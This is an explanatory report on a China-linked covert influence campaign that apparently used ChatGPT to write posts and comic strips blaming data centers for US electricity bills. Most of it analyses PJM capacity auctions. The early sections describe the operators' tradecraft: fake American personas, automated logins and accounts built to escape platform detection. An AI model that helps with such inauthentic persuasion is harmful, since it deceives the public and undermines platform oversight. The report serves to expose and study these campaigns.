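# Electricity prices and the power grid as themes in the China-linked campaign against US data centers

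## What OpenAI found and what the campaign said

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts likely run from China. The users posed as Americans and blamed AI data centers for rising electricity costs. AI companies need many data centers, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. The users had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips, which then appeared on the social network X alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI named the group Data Center Bandwagon. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) (PRC is the People's Republic of China) gives the full account and describes another banned group, Tech and Tariffs, which attacked US tariffs and technology policy.

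OpenAI classified Data Center Bandwagon as a covert influence operation, meaning an organised attempt to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are. The posts came from social media accounts that OpenAI judged inauthentic, meaning that they misrepresented who ran them or why. Posts can meet these definitions even if they are true. Many Americans already held the opinions expressed, and few people saw the posts. "The debate existed already," Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). An OpenAI official added that the company appeared not to have seen a China-linked operation use its models on this subject before. It remains to be settled how much of the message was true, and how much its truth matters when the people sending it lied about who they were.

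### Who ran the accounts

OpenAI judges that the operators likely belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial government clients. OpenAI's report does not name the company or the province.

Some of the evidence is weak by itself. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and asked for output in English and Chinese, but people also write Simplified Chinese in Singapore and in emigrant communities. The users also connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. People in China need a VPN to reach OpenAI's services because OpenAI does not allow access from there, but many private citizens use VPNs too.

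The work reports are stronger evidence. Users asked ChatGPT to draft and polish reports on their own activities, and they uploaded one that set out how to influence public opinion and build accounts that platforms would fail to detect. A report about Facebook recommended believable everyday personas, a mix of lifestyle and current-affairs posts, and exchanges between the team's own accounts that would look spontaneous. It also discussed paid advertising and backup accounts in case Facebook closed the main ones. Users also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms, and for help stripping links out of text and arranging usernames for a worksheet. All this looks like the routine work of an office that reports to someone. OpenAI does not explain which document pointed to provincial clients, so outsiders have to take that claim on trust.

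OpenAI did not establish that anyone in Beijing ordered the posts. It wrote that the activity "appears consistent with a commercial ecosystem that supports Party-state priorities", which leaves open who commissioned this particular job. A provincial client may have asked for material on data centers, or the contractor may have picked the subject itself because it was in the news and would look good in a report to the client. Nothing OpenAI published shows which of these happened.

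John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, blamed the Party itself, saying it "exploits our openness and works to divide Americans", as quoted in The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*. But he attributed the disguised methods only to "some elements in China". The blogger Andy Masley (2026) argued in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that the operators' behavior in this and similar cases made direction by the Party seem unlikely. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research and objected to "groundless attacks or smears". If OpenAI is right about the clients, the campaign is linked to the Chinese state, since provincial governments are part of it. But nobody has yet produced evidence that the national leadership directed these posts.

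### Audiences and dates

The operators mainly targeted Americans. They requested images and short comments in English for this audience, with the comments to post under the names of supposed Americans from various backgrounds.

The campaign's other audience was overseas Chinese. The same accounts tried to harass the dissident Li Ying and other commentators, and posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a former Chinese police officer's criticism of the United States. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li. OpenAI considered this work consistent with a role in supporting the Chinese government's priorities. The work is better evidence of a state client than anything in the posts about electricity.

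*Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, places the efforts in late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI's report gives no dates for the data center posts. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, later searched an archive of suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an unusual hashtag from the campaign, and found 90 posts, all from January, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The operators had therefore stopped, or X had stopped them, months before the public heard of the campaign.

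### The three themes

Most of what is known about the accounts' posts comes from summaries in OpenAI's report and a statement by X, plus a few screenshots. In its statement of 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found 200 accounts posting about AI and energy within a far larger bot farm, a mass of accounts under common control. X named no operators, but at least two of its example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report, as TechSpot (2026) pointed out, and Linvill called the two findings "very, very clearly connected". Both companies had probably found the same network. Their descriptions differ in emphasis, however, which matters for anyone who wants to test the claims.

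Higher bills are the theme that both OpenAI and X describe. According to OpenAI, the comments said that data centers and AI applications were increasing demand for electricity, that demand at peak times was pushing up "capacity prices", and that ordinary households ended up paying. Users also asked for comic strips on this subject, based on a regional newspaper's report about a grid operator's auction. X says more briefly that the posts claimed AI data centers were driving up household electricity prices.

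The claim that data centers strain the grid appears explicitly only in X's statement, which the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes at length. OpenAI writes about rising demand and peaks, but its summary does not mention a grid in trouble. But Axios described the comic strips as being about power grid capacity as well as prices, and several of the posts that Linvill found linked to local coverage of an auction in which the grid operator had failed to buy enough capacity to meet its reliability target.

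According to OpenAI, the users added text to generic images of the electricity market to support a story about ordinary people subsidising AI infrastructure. X described cartoons that showed data center operators "enriching themselves at the public's expense". Either claim could be true without the other. Households can, for example, subsidise a business that loses money. Testing this theme therefore requires asking both who pays for the power plants and lines that data centers need and who gains from the arrangement.

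### From a data center to a household bill

The campaign mainly argued that data centers' demand for electricity raises auction prices, which then raise families' bills. The grid operator in the posts was PJM, which runs the power grid and wholesale electricity market in all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, DC, a region of 67 million people.

Engineers measure power demand at any moment in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts; a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. One of the largest new data center sites, a campus planned in Michigan, would draw 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant, according to TechSpot. PJM's customers together drew about 94,000 MW on average between January and early July 2026, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that reviews PJM's markets. A 1.4-gigawatt campus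 running at full power would equal about 1.5 percent of that average.

A grid operator's basic job is to keep electricity supply and demand equal at every instant. PJM (2025) explains how it does this in a guide to its markets. For each hour of the next day, PJM accepts power plants' offers, cheapest first, until they cover the demand buyers have bid for, plus a reserve. On the day, it recalculates prices every five minutes and tells suppliers how much to produce. Utilities and other retail suppliers buy in this wholesale market and pass the cost on to their customers.

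CAPS (2024), the association of consumer advocates in the PJM states, names generation, transmission and distribution as the largest parts of a household electricity bill. *Electricity Costs Explained* (2026), a guide to bills in Ohio, shows that the two main components of the generation charge are energy and capacity.

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Who sets or approves it |
|---|---|---|
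| Generation: energy | The electricity a household uses | PJM's energy market, under federally approved rules |
| Generation: capacity | A promise by power plants and others to be available when needed | PJM's capacity auction, under federally approved rules |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines from power plants to local substations | Federal regulator, which approves the formulas |
| Distribution | Local poles and wires, and the utility's running costs and profit | State utility commission |
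| Riders and surcharges | Particular items, such as energy-efficiency programmes | State utility commission |

*Utility Rates and Basics*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers, explains that a utility earns its profit on the equipment it has built, through the distribution charge. The utility buys electricity on the market and passes that cost along without making a profit on it. Higher capacity prices therefore bring revenue initially to power plant owners, and none to the data center operators whom the cartoons showed getting rich.

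A large percentage increase in the price of capacity produces a much smaller percentage increase in a household's bill, because capacity is only one part of the bill. According to an older national average from the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, generation makes up 58 percent of the cost of electricity, distribution 29 percent and transmission 13 percent. Monitoring Analytics found that PJM's wholesale costs, which exclude distribution, were 63.5 percent energy, 17.4 percent transmission and 17.1 percent capacity in the first half of 2026. Capacity's share had been only about 7 percent in 2024. If the capacity charge doubled and nothing else changed, wholesale costs would rise by about 17 percent. A household's bill would rise by roughly 12 percent if wholesale costs make up seven tenths of it, as the national average suggests.

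A big customer's lower rate can mislead in a similar way. American households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and industrial customers 8.62 cents, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. (A kilowatt-hour is the energy a device drawing 1,000 watts uses in an hour.) Industrial customers can take power at higher voltages, which makes it cheaper to supply them, so the gap is not in itself a sign that households are subsidising anyone.

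### What a capacity auction is for

The comic strips were about capacity, the least familiar item on the bill. PJM's *Capacity Market (RPM)* compares capacity to the parking spaces at a shopping mall. The mall builds enough spaces for its busiest day of the year, and many are empty the rest of the time. A power system likewise needs enough plants for the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning, including some that seldom run and could not cover their costs by selling energy alone.

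In a capacity auction, power plant owners and customers who can cut their electricity use offer to be available in a future year in return for payment. PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve. Each utility or other supplier must then cover its share of the total with capacity it owns, buys under contract or obtains through the auction. PJM compares the offers with a demand formula that sets how much it will buy and at what price. The winners must offer their electricity in the energy market throughout that year and deliver in an emergency, or pay a penalty.

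The auction sets the capacity price, in dollars per megawatt of capacity per day ($/MW-day). At $100, a plant that sold 500 MW would receive $50,000 a day for its commitment, on top of what it earned from selling electricity. Each auction covers a delivery year, the twelve months from 1 June. PJM designed the auctions to run three years ahead so that investors would have time to build, but the interval has sometimes been far shorter. The auction held in 2024 covered the year that began in June 2025. The cost of that auction then passed into the supply portion of Maryland bills, at different times for different utilities, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Customers to see higher electric bills this fall, depending on consumption*.

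PJM buys capacity to meet the demand it forecasts, so a data center can raise the capacity price before it uses any power. Households may keep paying that price even if the data center opens late. According to Monitoring Analytics, the forecast used in the auction for 2025/26 included 7,927 MW of data center demand, and the one used in the auction for 2028/29 included 21,470 MW.

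## How a local news report became a social media post

On 17 December, PJM (2025) announced the results of its capacity auction for the 2027/28 delivery year. The Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news website, covered them on 29 December. In January, inauthentic accounts on X posted links to local coverage of the same auction, and some added AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich.

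The stages from news article to prompt to finished cartoon are fairly clear, because the operators did much of the work in ChatGPT, where OpenAI could see their requests. But nobody has published a record that follows one post through every stage. OpenAI thought it ironic that the operators had used American AI to write about American AI, and could not tell why they had chosen it over a Chinese model.

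### The article

OpenAI wrote that the users had asked for comic strips based on "a legitimate regional paper". It named neither the paper nor the grid operator. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts*, took the mention of capacity auctions as a sign that the operator was PJM. That was a reasonable guess, but grid operators in New England and the Midwest hold capacity auctions too. The posts that Linvill found are better evidence, since TNW reported that several of them linked to local coverage of PJM's auction for 2027/28.

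Screenshots that X published in August showed accounts sharing a Southern Maryland Chronicle article about data centers, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The article is probably the Chronicle's report of 29 December, which covers the right auction and appeared just before the posts did. The users may also have given that report to ChatGPT, although they could have worked from one newspaper's article and linked to another's.

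The wording provides one further hint. David Higgins II, who owns and publishes the Chronicle and wrote the report, attributed the growth in demand to "data centers and artificial intelligence applications". According to OpenAI, the users wanted the comments to blame "data centers and AI applications". PJM had blamed only data centers, and it mentioned artificial intelligence only in describing a project with Google to speed up studies of new power plants. But the phrase is common and OpenAI was paraphrasing, so the match is weak evidence.

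The figures are not enough to identify the article either, because many newsrooms took them from the same announcement. *PJM Electricity Auction Prices Again At Cap* (2025), a post about the auction on the Pennsylvania blog PA Environment Daily, lists stories by Bloomberg, Reuters, the trade publication Utility Dive and the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY.

Higgins took nearly all his numbers from PJM's press release, including the price, the amount of capacity bought, the 6,623 MW shortfall against the reliability requirement, the growth in forecast demand and the mix of fuels. His main quotation also matches the release. In it, the PJM executive Stu Bresler said that demand from data centers "continues to far outstrip new supply". Higgins then added reactions from politicians and power companies. He quoted half of a four-sentence statement by Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, which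 PA Environment Daily had printed in full on the day of the auction.

Small newsrooms often work this way, and in this case the numbers the posts relied on originally came from the grid operator, PJM. Anyone who followed a link to the Chronicle and checked its figures against PJM's release would have found them correct.

Higgins had already dropped some of PJM's qualifications. PJM had explained that capacity makes up "a fraction of wholesale electricity costs", and that wholesale costs are only part of a household's bill. Higgins wrote only that capacity charges "form a portion of supply costs". He left out PJM's point that some suppliers do not pay the auction price because they own power plants or have contracts with them. He also did not mention local opposition, which PJM had named as one of the things delaying new power plants. These omissions do not look slanted, since he had to fit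 a long technical release into a short article and kept enough of the caveats for a careful reader to notice them.

Higgins told the Washington Free Beacon that the Chronicle had not paid for or authorised the promotion, and that "we have no relationship with those accounts". He said he did not know who ran them and could not control how other people shared articles that anyone can read. A link to an article does not show that its publisher consented, and nobody has produced evidence against him.

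### What the users asked ChatGPT to write

According to OpenAI's summary, the users told ChatGPT that the comments should link peak demand and capacity prices to data centers, and then to household bills.

Higgins had given a basis for each of these steps, so if the Chronicle's report was the source, the users did not need to invent any of them. He had also given reasons for caution, which the requested argument left out.

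| What the comments were to argue | What Higgins reported | What he also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand is raising capacity prices | PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen, and the auction ended at the price cap | The price was only 1.3 percent above the previous auction's; slow permitting was holding back new power plants |
| The new demand comes from data centers and AI | Data centers accounted for nearly all of the increase in the forecast | A state senator blamed the early closure of power plants for rising prices |
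| Ordinary households pay | Higher auction prices usually push electricity rates up | The effect depends on the utility's rates and on state oversight |

The most important omission was slow permitting, because prices rise when demand outruns supply and the comments dealt only with demand. Higgins quoted two associations of power plant owners, the Electric Power Supply Association and the PJM Power Providers Group, which wanted governments to remove delays in permitting and siting and to address equipment shortages. He also reported that about 57 gigawatts of proposed projects had completed PJM's studies, but that many still faced obstacles such as permits and financing. At full output, those projects could power roughly forty campuses like the one planned in Michigan.

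Blame for the slow pace is disputed. PJM said that factors "unrelated to PJM" were delaying or stopping many of the approved projects. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade association, said that PJM itself was struggling to connect new plants and that some had waited in its queue for four or five years, according to PA Environment Daily. The requested comments gave angry customers only one target, but a fuller version of the story would have given them several others, including state permitting offices and PJM.

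The point about plant closures is weaker. It came from Gene Yaw, the Republican chair of the Pennsylvania Senate's energy committee, who argued that policies favoring renewable energy had shut down reliable plants before anyone had built replacements. Yaw was attacking Shapiro at the time, and Higgins reported the remark as one side of a political quarrel. PA Environment Daily quoted Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expressing almost the opposite view, that barriers to building renewables were among the causes of the shortage. A writer summarizing the auction fairly did not have to accept Yaw's explanation, but could hardly present data centers as the whole cause without ignoring an argument that took up a full paragraph of the article.

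Higgins was writing for customers of two local utilities, Pepco and the Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative. He told them that higher auction prices normally put "upward pressure on rates" and that the exact effect would vary. The comments were meant to say that ordinary households ended up paying the costs. That is true, but a reader in Maryland or Ohio could not learn from it how much their bill would rise, or when.

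A social media comment has little room for detail, and Americans who spoke under their own names left out much the same things. On the day of the auction, John Quigley, of the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania, said that PJM was "forcing consumers to subsidize" data centers, according to PA Environment Daily. The campaign's theme of ordinary people subsidising AI infrastructure is almost the same claim, and the operators could have found it in many American articles.

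This may also explain why ChatGPT complied with the requests about electricity. It refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, but OpenAI mentions no refusal of these requests. A student or a local campaigner might ask for a comic strip about an auction and a few comments on its effects. Such a request would be objectionable only if one knew who was going to post the results and under what name.

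### The comic strips and the edited images

The campaign's operators used two kinds of picture, including new drawings that ChatGPT made for comic strips. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) describes drawings of executives and robots with bags of money, in which "ordinary people" bear the cost of AI. The cartoons among Linvill's posts showed data center operators growing rich as families opened their electricity bills, according to The Next Web.

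These drawings went further than the article. Higgins had written about supply, demand, prices and bills, and neither he nor PJM had mentioned the profits of data center operators. Rutigliano had complained at the time that existing power plants would collect nearly all of the money from the auction, so an accurate cartoon would have given the bags to the owners of those plants.

The robots and executives may have been the users' idea or ChatGPT's. OpenAI says the users asked for comic strips about capacity auction prices, but it has not published the prompts. Political cartoons often feature a fat man with a sack of cash, and an image model might well produce something similar when asked to draw high prices and struggling families. The operators chose to post the result in either case, but the published evidence does not establish whether the accusation of profiteering was a deliberate theme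 of the campaign.

The second method took less effort. The users uploaded generic pictures about the electricity market and had ChatGPT add text to them. OpenAI published one example, showing an ordinary image of a data center beside the altered version that a likely inauthentic account posted on X. The picture didn't show who paid for the data center's electricity, so it was no evidence that ordinary people were subsidising AI.

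The team's work reports suggest that it used pictures to reach more people in the regions it targeted. One of the objectives they listed was to produce "visually appealing content" for this purpose. Capacity prices are a dry subject, and a comic strip is a sensible way to get people to look at them. Consumer groups and newspapers use cartoons for the same reason.

### Posting on X

In the last stage, the accounts posted the material on X with links to genuine news. Most of the posts Linvill recovered were mainly a link, according to TNW. Others carried the cartoons. A typical post therefore contained little that the operators had written, sometimes perhaps only the hashtags.

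The links put the name of a real newsroom next to an account with no reputation of its own, and they gave a supposed local resident something natural to share. But if the link led to the December report, it would have complicated a simple message, because anyone who clicked on it would have read about the permitting delays, the plant closures and the warning that effects on bills would vary.

OpenAI lists three of the hashtags: #datacenters, #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess. The first is an obvious choice, but the second is odd, because people who are angry about an electricity bill seldom know that a capacity auction contributed to it, and even fewer would search for the term on social media. It reads as though someone had simply turned the article's subject into a hashtag.

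The third hashtag, #datacentersuccess, is odder because it sounds like praise, yet the cartoon it labelled was hostile to data centers. The operators may have chosen English keywords without much feeling for them, or they may have wanted supporters of data centers to see the posts. OpenAI does not say which. Carelessness seems more likely, because the operators also appear to have put little thought into #capacityauction, a hashtag so rare that it later helped Linvill find the posts.

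In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta found the network typical of most Chinese influence operations she had seen over seven years. DiResta used to study such campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which examined accounts taken down by social media companies. She described the method as "Spray-and-pray. Mediocre content." That fits the accounts in Linvill's data, each of which posted two or three times before X suspended it.

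### The personas and the plan for Facebook

The operators wanted the comments to appear to come from Americans of various backgrounds. OpenAI does not list the characters they invented for the posts about electricity, but it says that in their work aimed at overseas Chinese, they posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States.

A persona of that kind suits the argument about bills particularly well. PJM's figures are true no matter who repeats them, but the argument that households have to pay is more persuasive from someone who appears to live in one.

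The operators also wanted to work at scale. Besides the code for automatic logins, they asked ChatGPT for help managing interactions across several platforms and had it turn lists of usernames into links to X and YouTube. OpenAI does not say how many comments about electricity they requested, but it reports that Tech and Tariffs users often asked for a specific number of short comments in a colloquial tone. Both groups seem to have requested comments in batches.

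The team planned to move more slowly on Facebook, where the everyday personas would first have to establish themselves. It would study Facebook's groups, pages, hashtags and recommendations to see how each could bring in new readers. It would also combine unpaid posts with advertising, test different topics and formats on different audiences, and adjust as it went. Much of this is standard marketing practice, except for the use of invented people.

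It is unclear how much of the plan the team carried out. OpenAI writes that the group's output went onto multiple platforms, but every post about data centers that it describes was on X. The X accounts that Linvill found, which used the hashtag #capacityauction, bore little resemblance to the personas in the Facebook report. Each posted only two or three times, mostly links, and showed almost nothing of a daily life. The team may have been saving its better work for Facebook. It may also have written the report, with its trustworthy personas and carefully tested audiences, largely to impress a manager or a client.

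## Higher bills: how data center demand raises the capacity price

The comments that the operators requested claimed that data centers push up PJM's capacity price and that households end up paying. This is easier to check than most political claims because PJM publishes the rules and results of its auctions, and its market monitor studies each one. The claim is mostly correct. Data centers have added billions of dollars to the cost of capacity. But the price rose most in July 2024, two auctions before the one mentioned in the posts, and by then the region was also losing power plants faster than it was replacing them.

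### How the auction arrives at a price

PJM begins by forecasting the highest demand of the delivery year. Its model estimates ordinary demand from past weather, economic growth and the equipment people own. Utilities then report the large new customers they expect. Most data center demand enters the forecast through these reports, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a study by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues for New Jersey's utility regulator.

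Next, PJM works out how much capacity would limit shortages to one in ten years. It simulates thousands of combinations of weather and breakdowns to find the smallest reserve that is enough. For 2027/28, that reserve was 20 percent above peak demand. PJM counts plants at less than their full size because some will break down or run short of fuel when the system needs them. A 100 MW battery that can run for eight hours counts as 70 MW. Counted this way, the reliability requirement for 2027/28 was 152,400 MW, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025).

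PJM's capacity requirement was about 6,300 MW higher than a year earlier. Roughly 4,900 MW of the increase came from higher forecast demand, and the rest came from a larger reserve target. PJM attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW growth in forecast peak demand to data centers, which therefore account for about three quarters of the rise in the requirement.

PJM uses a demand curve to set how much it will pay for capacity, with higher prices when capacity is short and lower prices when it is plentiful. In the current version, PJM pays the maximum price until it has 99 percent of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and nothing at 106 percent. A change of a few percent in supply or demand can therefore move the price a long way. S&P Global (2026) estimated that 8 percent more demand in 2040 would add $104/MW-day to the capacity price.

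The owners of nearly all existing power plants must take part in the auction. For each plant, they offer the lowest payment they would accept to commit it for the year. PJM limits these offers because a few large sellers could otherwise push up the price. It ranks the offers from lowest to highest and accepts them until the resulting supply curve meets the demand curve. Every seller it accepts receives the same price, even if the seller asked for less.

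A small hypothetical system needs 100 MW. Power plant owners offer 90 MW at $30/MW-day, another 10 MW at $60 and a last 10 MW at $300. PJM accepts the first two offers and pays $60 for each of the 100 MW, or $6,000 a day. If a data center then adds 5 MW of demand, PJM has to accept half of the last offer, which raises the price to $300 for all 105 MW and the total to $31,500 a day. A 5 percent increase in demand has more than quintupled the total cost. The data center pays $1,500 a day for its 5 MW, while the other customers pay $24,000 a day more than before for the same 100 MW.

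Economists have argued over the single price for decades. Its defenders say it encourages owners to offer at cost, since a low offer does not reduce what they receive. Critics object that a price high enough to attract a few new plants also goes to all the old ones, including those that would have stayed open for far less. The usual alternative is to pay each seller the price it offered. But sellers would then probably stop offering at cost and try to guess the highest price PJM would accept.

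The real auctions have run short of cheap offers, much like the imaginary one. For 2021/22, PJM turned down about 22,000 MW of offers from power plants and from customers willing to cut their use, according to figures in its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The total fell to about 8,500 MW for 2024/25 and about 1,000 MW for 2025/26.

### Prices from 2024/25 to 2028/29

As the surplus disappeared, the price rose more than ninefold from one auction to the next. It has been near $330 since.

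| Delivery year | Capacity price ($/MW-day) | PJM's simulated price without the cap ($/MW-day) | Capacity bought times price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | Cap not yet in force | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | Cap not yet in force | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 388.57 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 529.80 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 554.72 | $16.4 billion |

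These prices apply to most or all of the region. Two zones had much higher prices in 2025/26. The price was $466.35 in Baltimore Gas and Electric's zone and $444.26 in the zone of Dominion, which serves much of Virginia.

The rise looks steepest when measured from 2024/25, which had the lowest price in the eleven years that PJM lists. The price averaged about $85 from 2018/19 to 2024/25 and reached $164.77 in 2018/19. The 2027/28 price is eleven and a half times the 2024/25 price, but about four times that seven-year average. Even the comparison with the average is rough, because PJM changed how it discounts plants in 2025/26, so a megawatt of capacity no longer means quite the same thing.

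### The price cap

PJM and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro agreed on the price cap after the first jump in the capacity price. The federal regulator approved it in April 2025, together with a price floor, according to Power Magazine. The cap protects customers from extreme prices, and the floor reassures investors that prices will not collapse.

All three auctions since then have ended exactly at the cap. The price changed slightly, from $329.17 to $333.44 and then to $325, only because PJM changed a percentage used to calculate the cap. The cap is a constant $256.75 for each megawatt of a plant's full size. PJM converts it into a price per discounted megawatt using a standard gas turbine, which it counted at 78 percent of full size for the first of these auctions, 77 percent for the second and 79 percent for the third. The 1.3 percent rise that Higgins reported in December 2025 and the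 2.5 percent fall that PJM (2026) announced in July are therefore not evidence of a change in supply or demand.

The simulated prices are more informative than the official price, which did not change. They rose with each auction, which suggests that the shortage was getting worse. PJM warns that sellers might have made different offers without the cap. The last simulated price may also understate the scarcity, because it is close to a ceiling of about $550 that PJM describes in its ordinary demand curve.

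The market monitor estimated that the price cap cut the cost of capacity by $3.2 billion for 2026/27 and $9.9 billion for 2027/28, according to two Utility Dive reports. PJM's simulation for 2028/29 implies a further saving of $13.3 billion. An account that blames data centers for expensive capacity is therefore incomplete unless it adds that customers have so far avoided much of the increase.

But a low price discourages people from building the power plants that would end the shortage. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research said that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable, according to Utility Dive's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). The auction for 2028/29 attracted only about 525 MW of new capacity.

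The cap originally covered two auctions. In February 2026, PJM's board decided to extend it to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30, according to S&P Global. PJM scheduled the 2029/30 auction for December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone it until data centers were out of the forecast, arguing that consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily. PJM had published no result by 5 December. Any resulting price would probably be close to the cap again.

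### How much the market monitor attributes to data centers

Monitoring Analytics estimates how much data centers add to the cost of capacity by rerunning the auction without them. It removes their demand from the forecast, leaves everything else unchanged, and subtracts the resulting cost from the actual cost. It tests other changes in the same way. Its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), for example, applies the cap and floor to an auction that was held without them.

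The monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025/26 cost to data centers, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) gives $23.1 billion for the first three auctions combined, including $6.5 billion for the third, which leaves about $7.3 billion for the second. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, gave Utility Dive the 2028/29 figure for *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

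| Delivery year | Actual cost | Attributed to data centers | Share | Cost without data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | $8.8 billion |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | $10.1 billion |

Over the four auctions, this comes to $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent. By the monitor's estimate, data centers raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction from $9.9 billion to $16.4 billion, an increase of about two thirds.

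The amounts fall from year to year even though the data center demand in the forecasts nearly tripled over the same period, probably because of the cap and floor. Moving the price from the floor to the cap adds about $7.5 billion to the cost of an auction, so if the monitor's reruns kept both limits, it could not have attributed more than that to any cause. Its estimate for 2026/27 is almost that high. The declining figures therefore do not show that data centers matter less than they did.

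About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 is for data centers that were unfinished but might be running by the start of the delivery year, according to Utility Dive. The campaign's operators wanted comments saying that data centers were increasing demand. In this auction, the demand expected from new data centers mattered far more than the electricity that data centers were already using. The monitor's figures cover every kind of data center, so they don't show how much of the cost is due to AI.

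The estimates measure what data centers add to everyone's costs, not what data centers pay. This method would attribute $25,500 a day to the data center in the imaginary system above, whose own capacity cost $1,500. The result also depends on what one chooses to remove. If the owners in that system had offered another 10 MW at $60, the data center would not have raised the price, so one could just as well attribute the increase to the missing power plant.

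### Other explanations for the price

Many who dispute the emphasis on data centers point instead to the missing power plants or to PJM's rules. The Joint Consumer Advocates (2024), a group that included the Illinois attorney general and the official advocates for customers in Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio and Washington, DC, complained to the federal regulator that record prices for 2025/26 had occurred "despite the existence of adequate supply resources". They blamed the design of the auction. Utility Dive reported that an earlier complaint had attacked PJM's exclusion from the auction of some old power plants that it was paying to stay open for reliability. Leaving them out made supply look scarcer than it was.

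PJM changed this rule, and from 2026/27 onward it entered certain plants of this kind at a price of zero. The capacity price still rose to the cap. The old rule may have made the first jump larger, but it cannot explain why prices stayed high.

The market monitor also criticised PJM's rules after the first jump, including the new method of discounting power plants. PJM (2024) replied that under a different framework the price would have reached the maximum across the whole region, and accused the monitor of ignoring some of its own earlier recommendations. The monitor later estimated that even without any data centers, capacity for 2025/26 would have cost $5.4 billion, compared with $2.2 billion the year before. Part of that increase came from Dominion's customers rejoining the auction, but power plants had also closed, and the region's total generating capacity had fallen by about 5,000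 MW.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, make the most forceful case against PJM. They spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to set its reserves, and estimated that errors in it had cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They consider PJM's auction design and modelling the main reason bills in the region rose by around 20 percent. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells information about power supplies for data centers. It offers the reconstructed model only to paying clients, so the estimate is hard for outsiders to check. According to Lahvis and colleagues, the consultancy E3, which PJM had hired to review its model, found several weaknesses but judged the model generally reasonable.

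Even if the $12 billion figure is right, data centers still share responsibility for higher bills. An error of a few thousand megawatts costs little when PJM is turning down 20,000 MW of offers, but it costs a lot when supply is tight, and growth in data center demand helped make it tight. The $12 billion and the monitor's $29.4 billion overlap, so neither their sum nor their difference is meaningful.

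Other explanations address why high prices have not led to new plants. Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, argue that the market has come to depend too heavily on short-term prices. Lahvis and colleagues agree that a one-year price guarantee is too weak a signal for someone planning a power plant, especially while PJM is rewriting the rules. They also cite slow permits and a global shortage of equipment. A new gas plant in PJM cost an estimated $1,100 per kilowatt to build in 2022, while recent estimates for gas plants run as high as $3,000.

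Yet Lahvis and colleagues also call data centers the primary driver of the current risk of shortage, and PJM itself blames the combination of "an unprecedented surge in data center load" and trouble in global supply chains. The fairest reading of the evidence seems to be that demand from data centers grew quickly in a region that could no longer add supply fast enough. The campaign was right about the growth in demand but did not mention the problems with supply.

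### What it costs a household

Suppose a household draws 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) at peak demand, on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning running. At $333.44/MW-day, its capacity would cost about $1 a day, or $30 a month. At the 2024/25 price, it would have cost $2.64 a month.

The monthly bill for capacity rose by about $22 in June 2025, when the price went to $269.92, and by a further $5.40 in June 2026. The auction that the January posts were about will add roughly 40 cents a month. If the market monitor's 40 percent applies to the $30, data centers account for about $12 of it.

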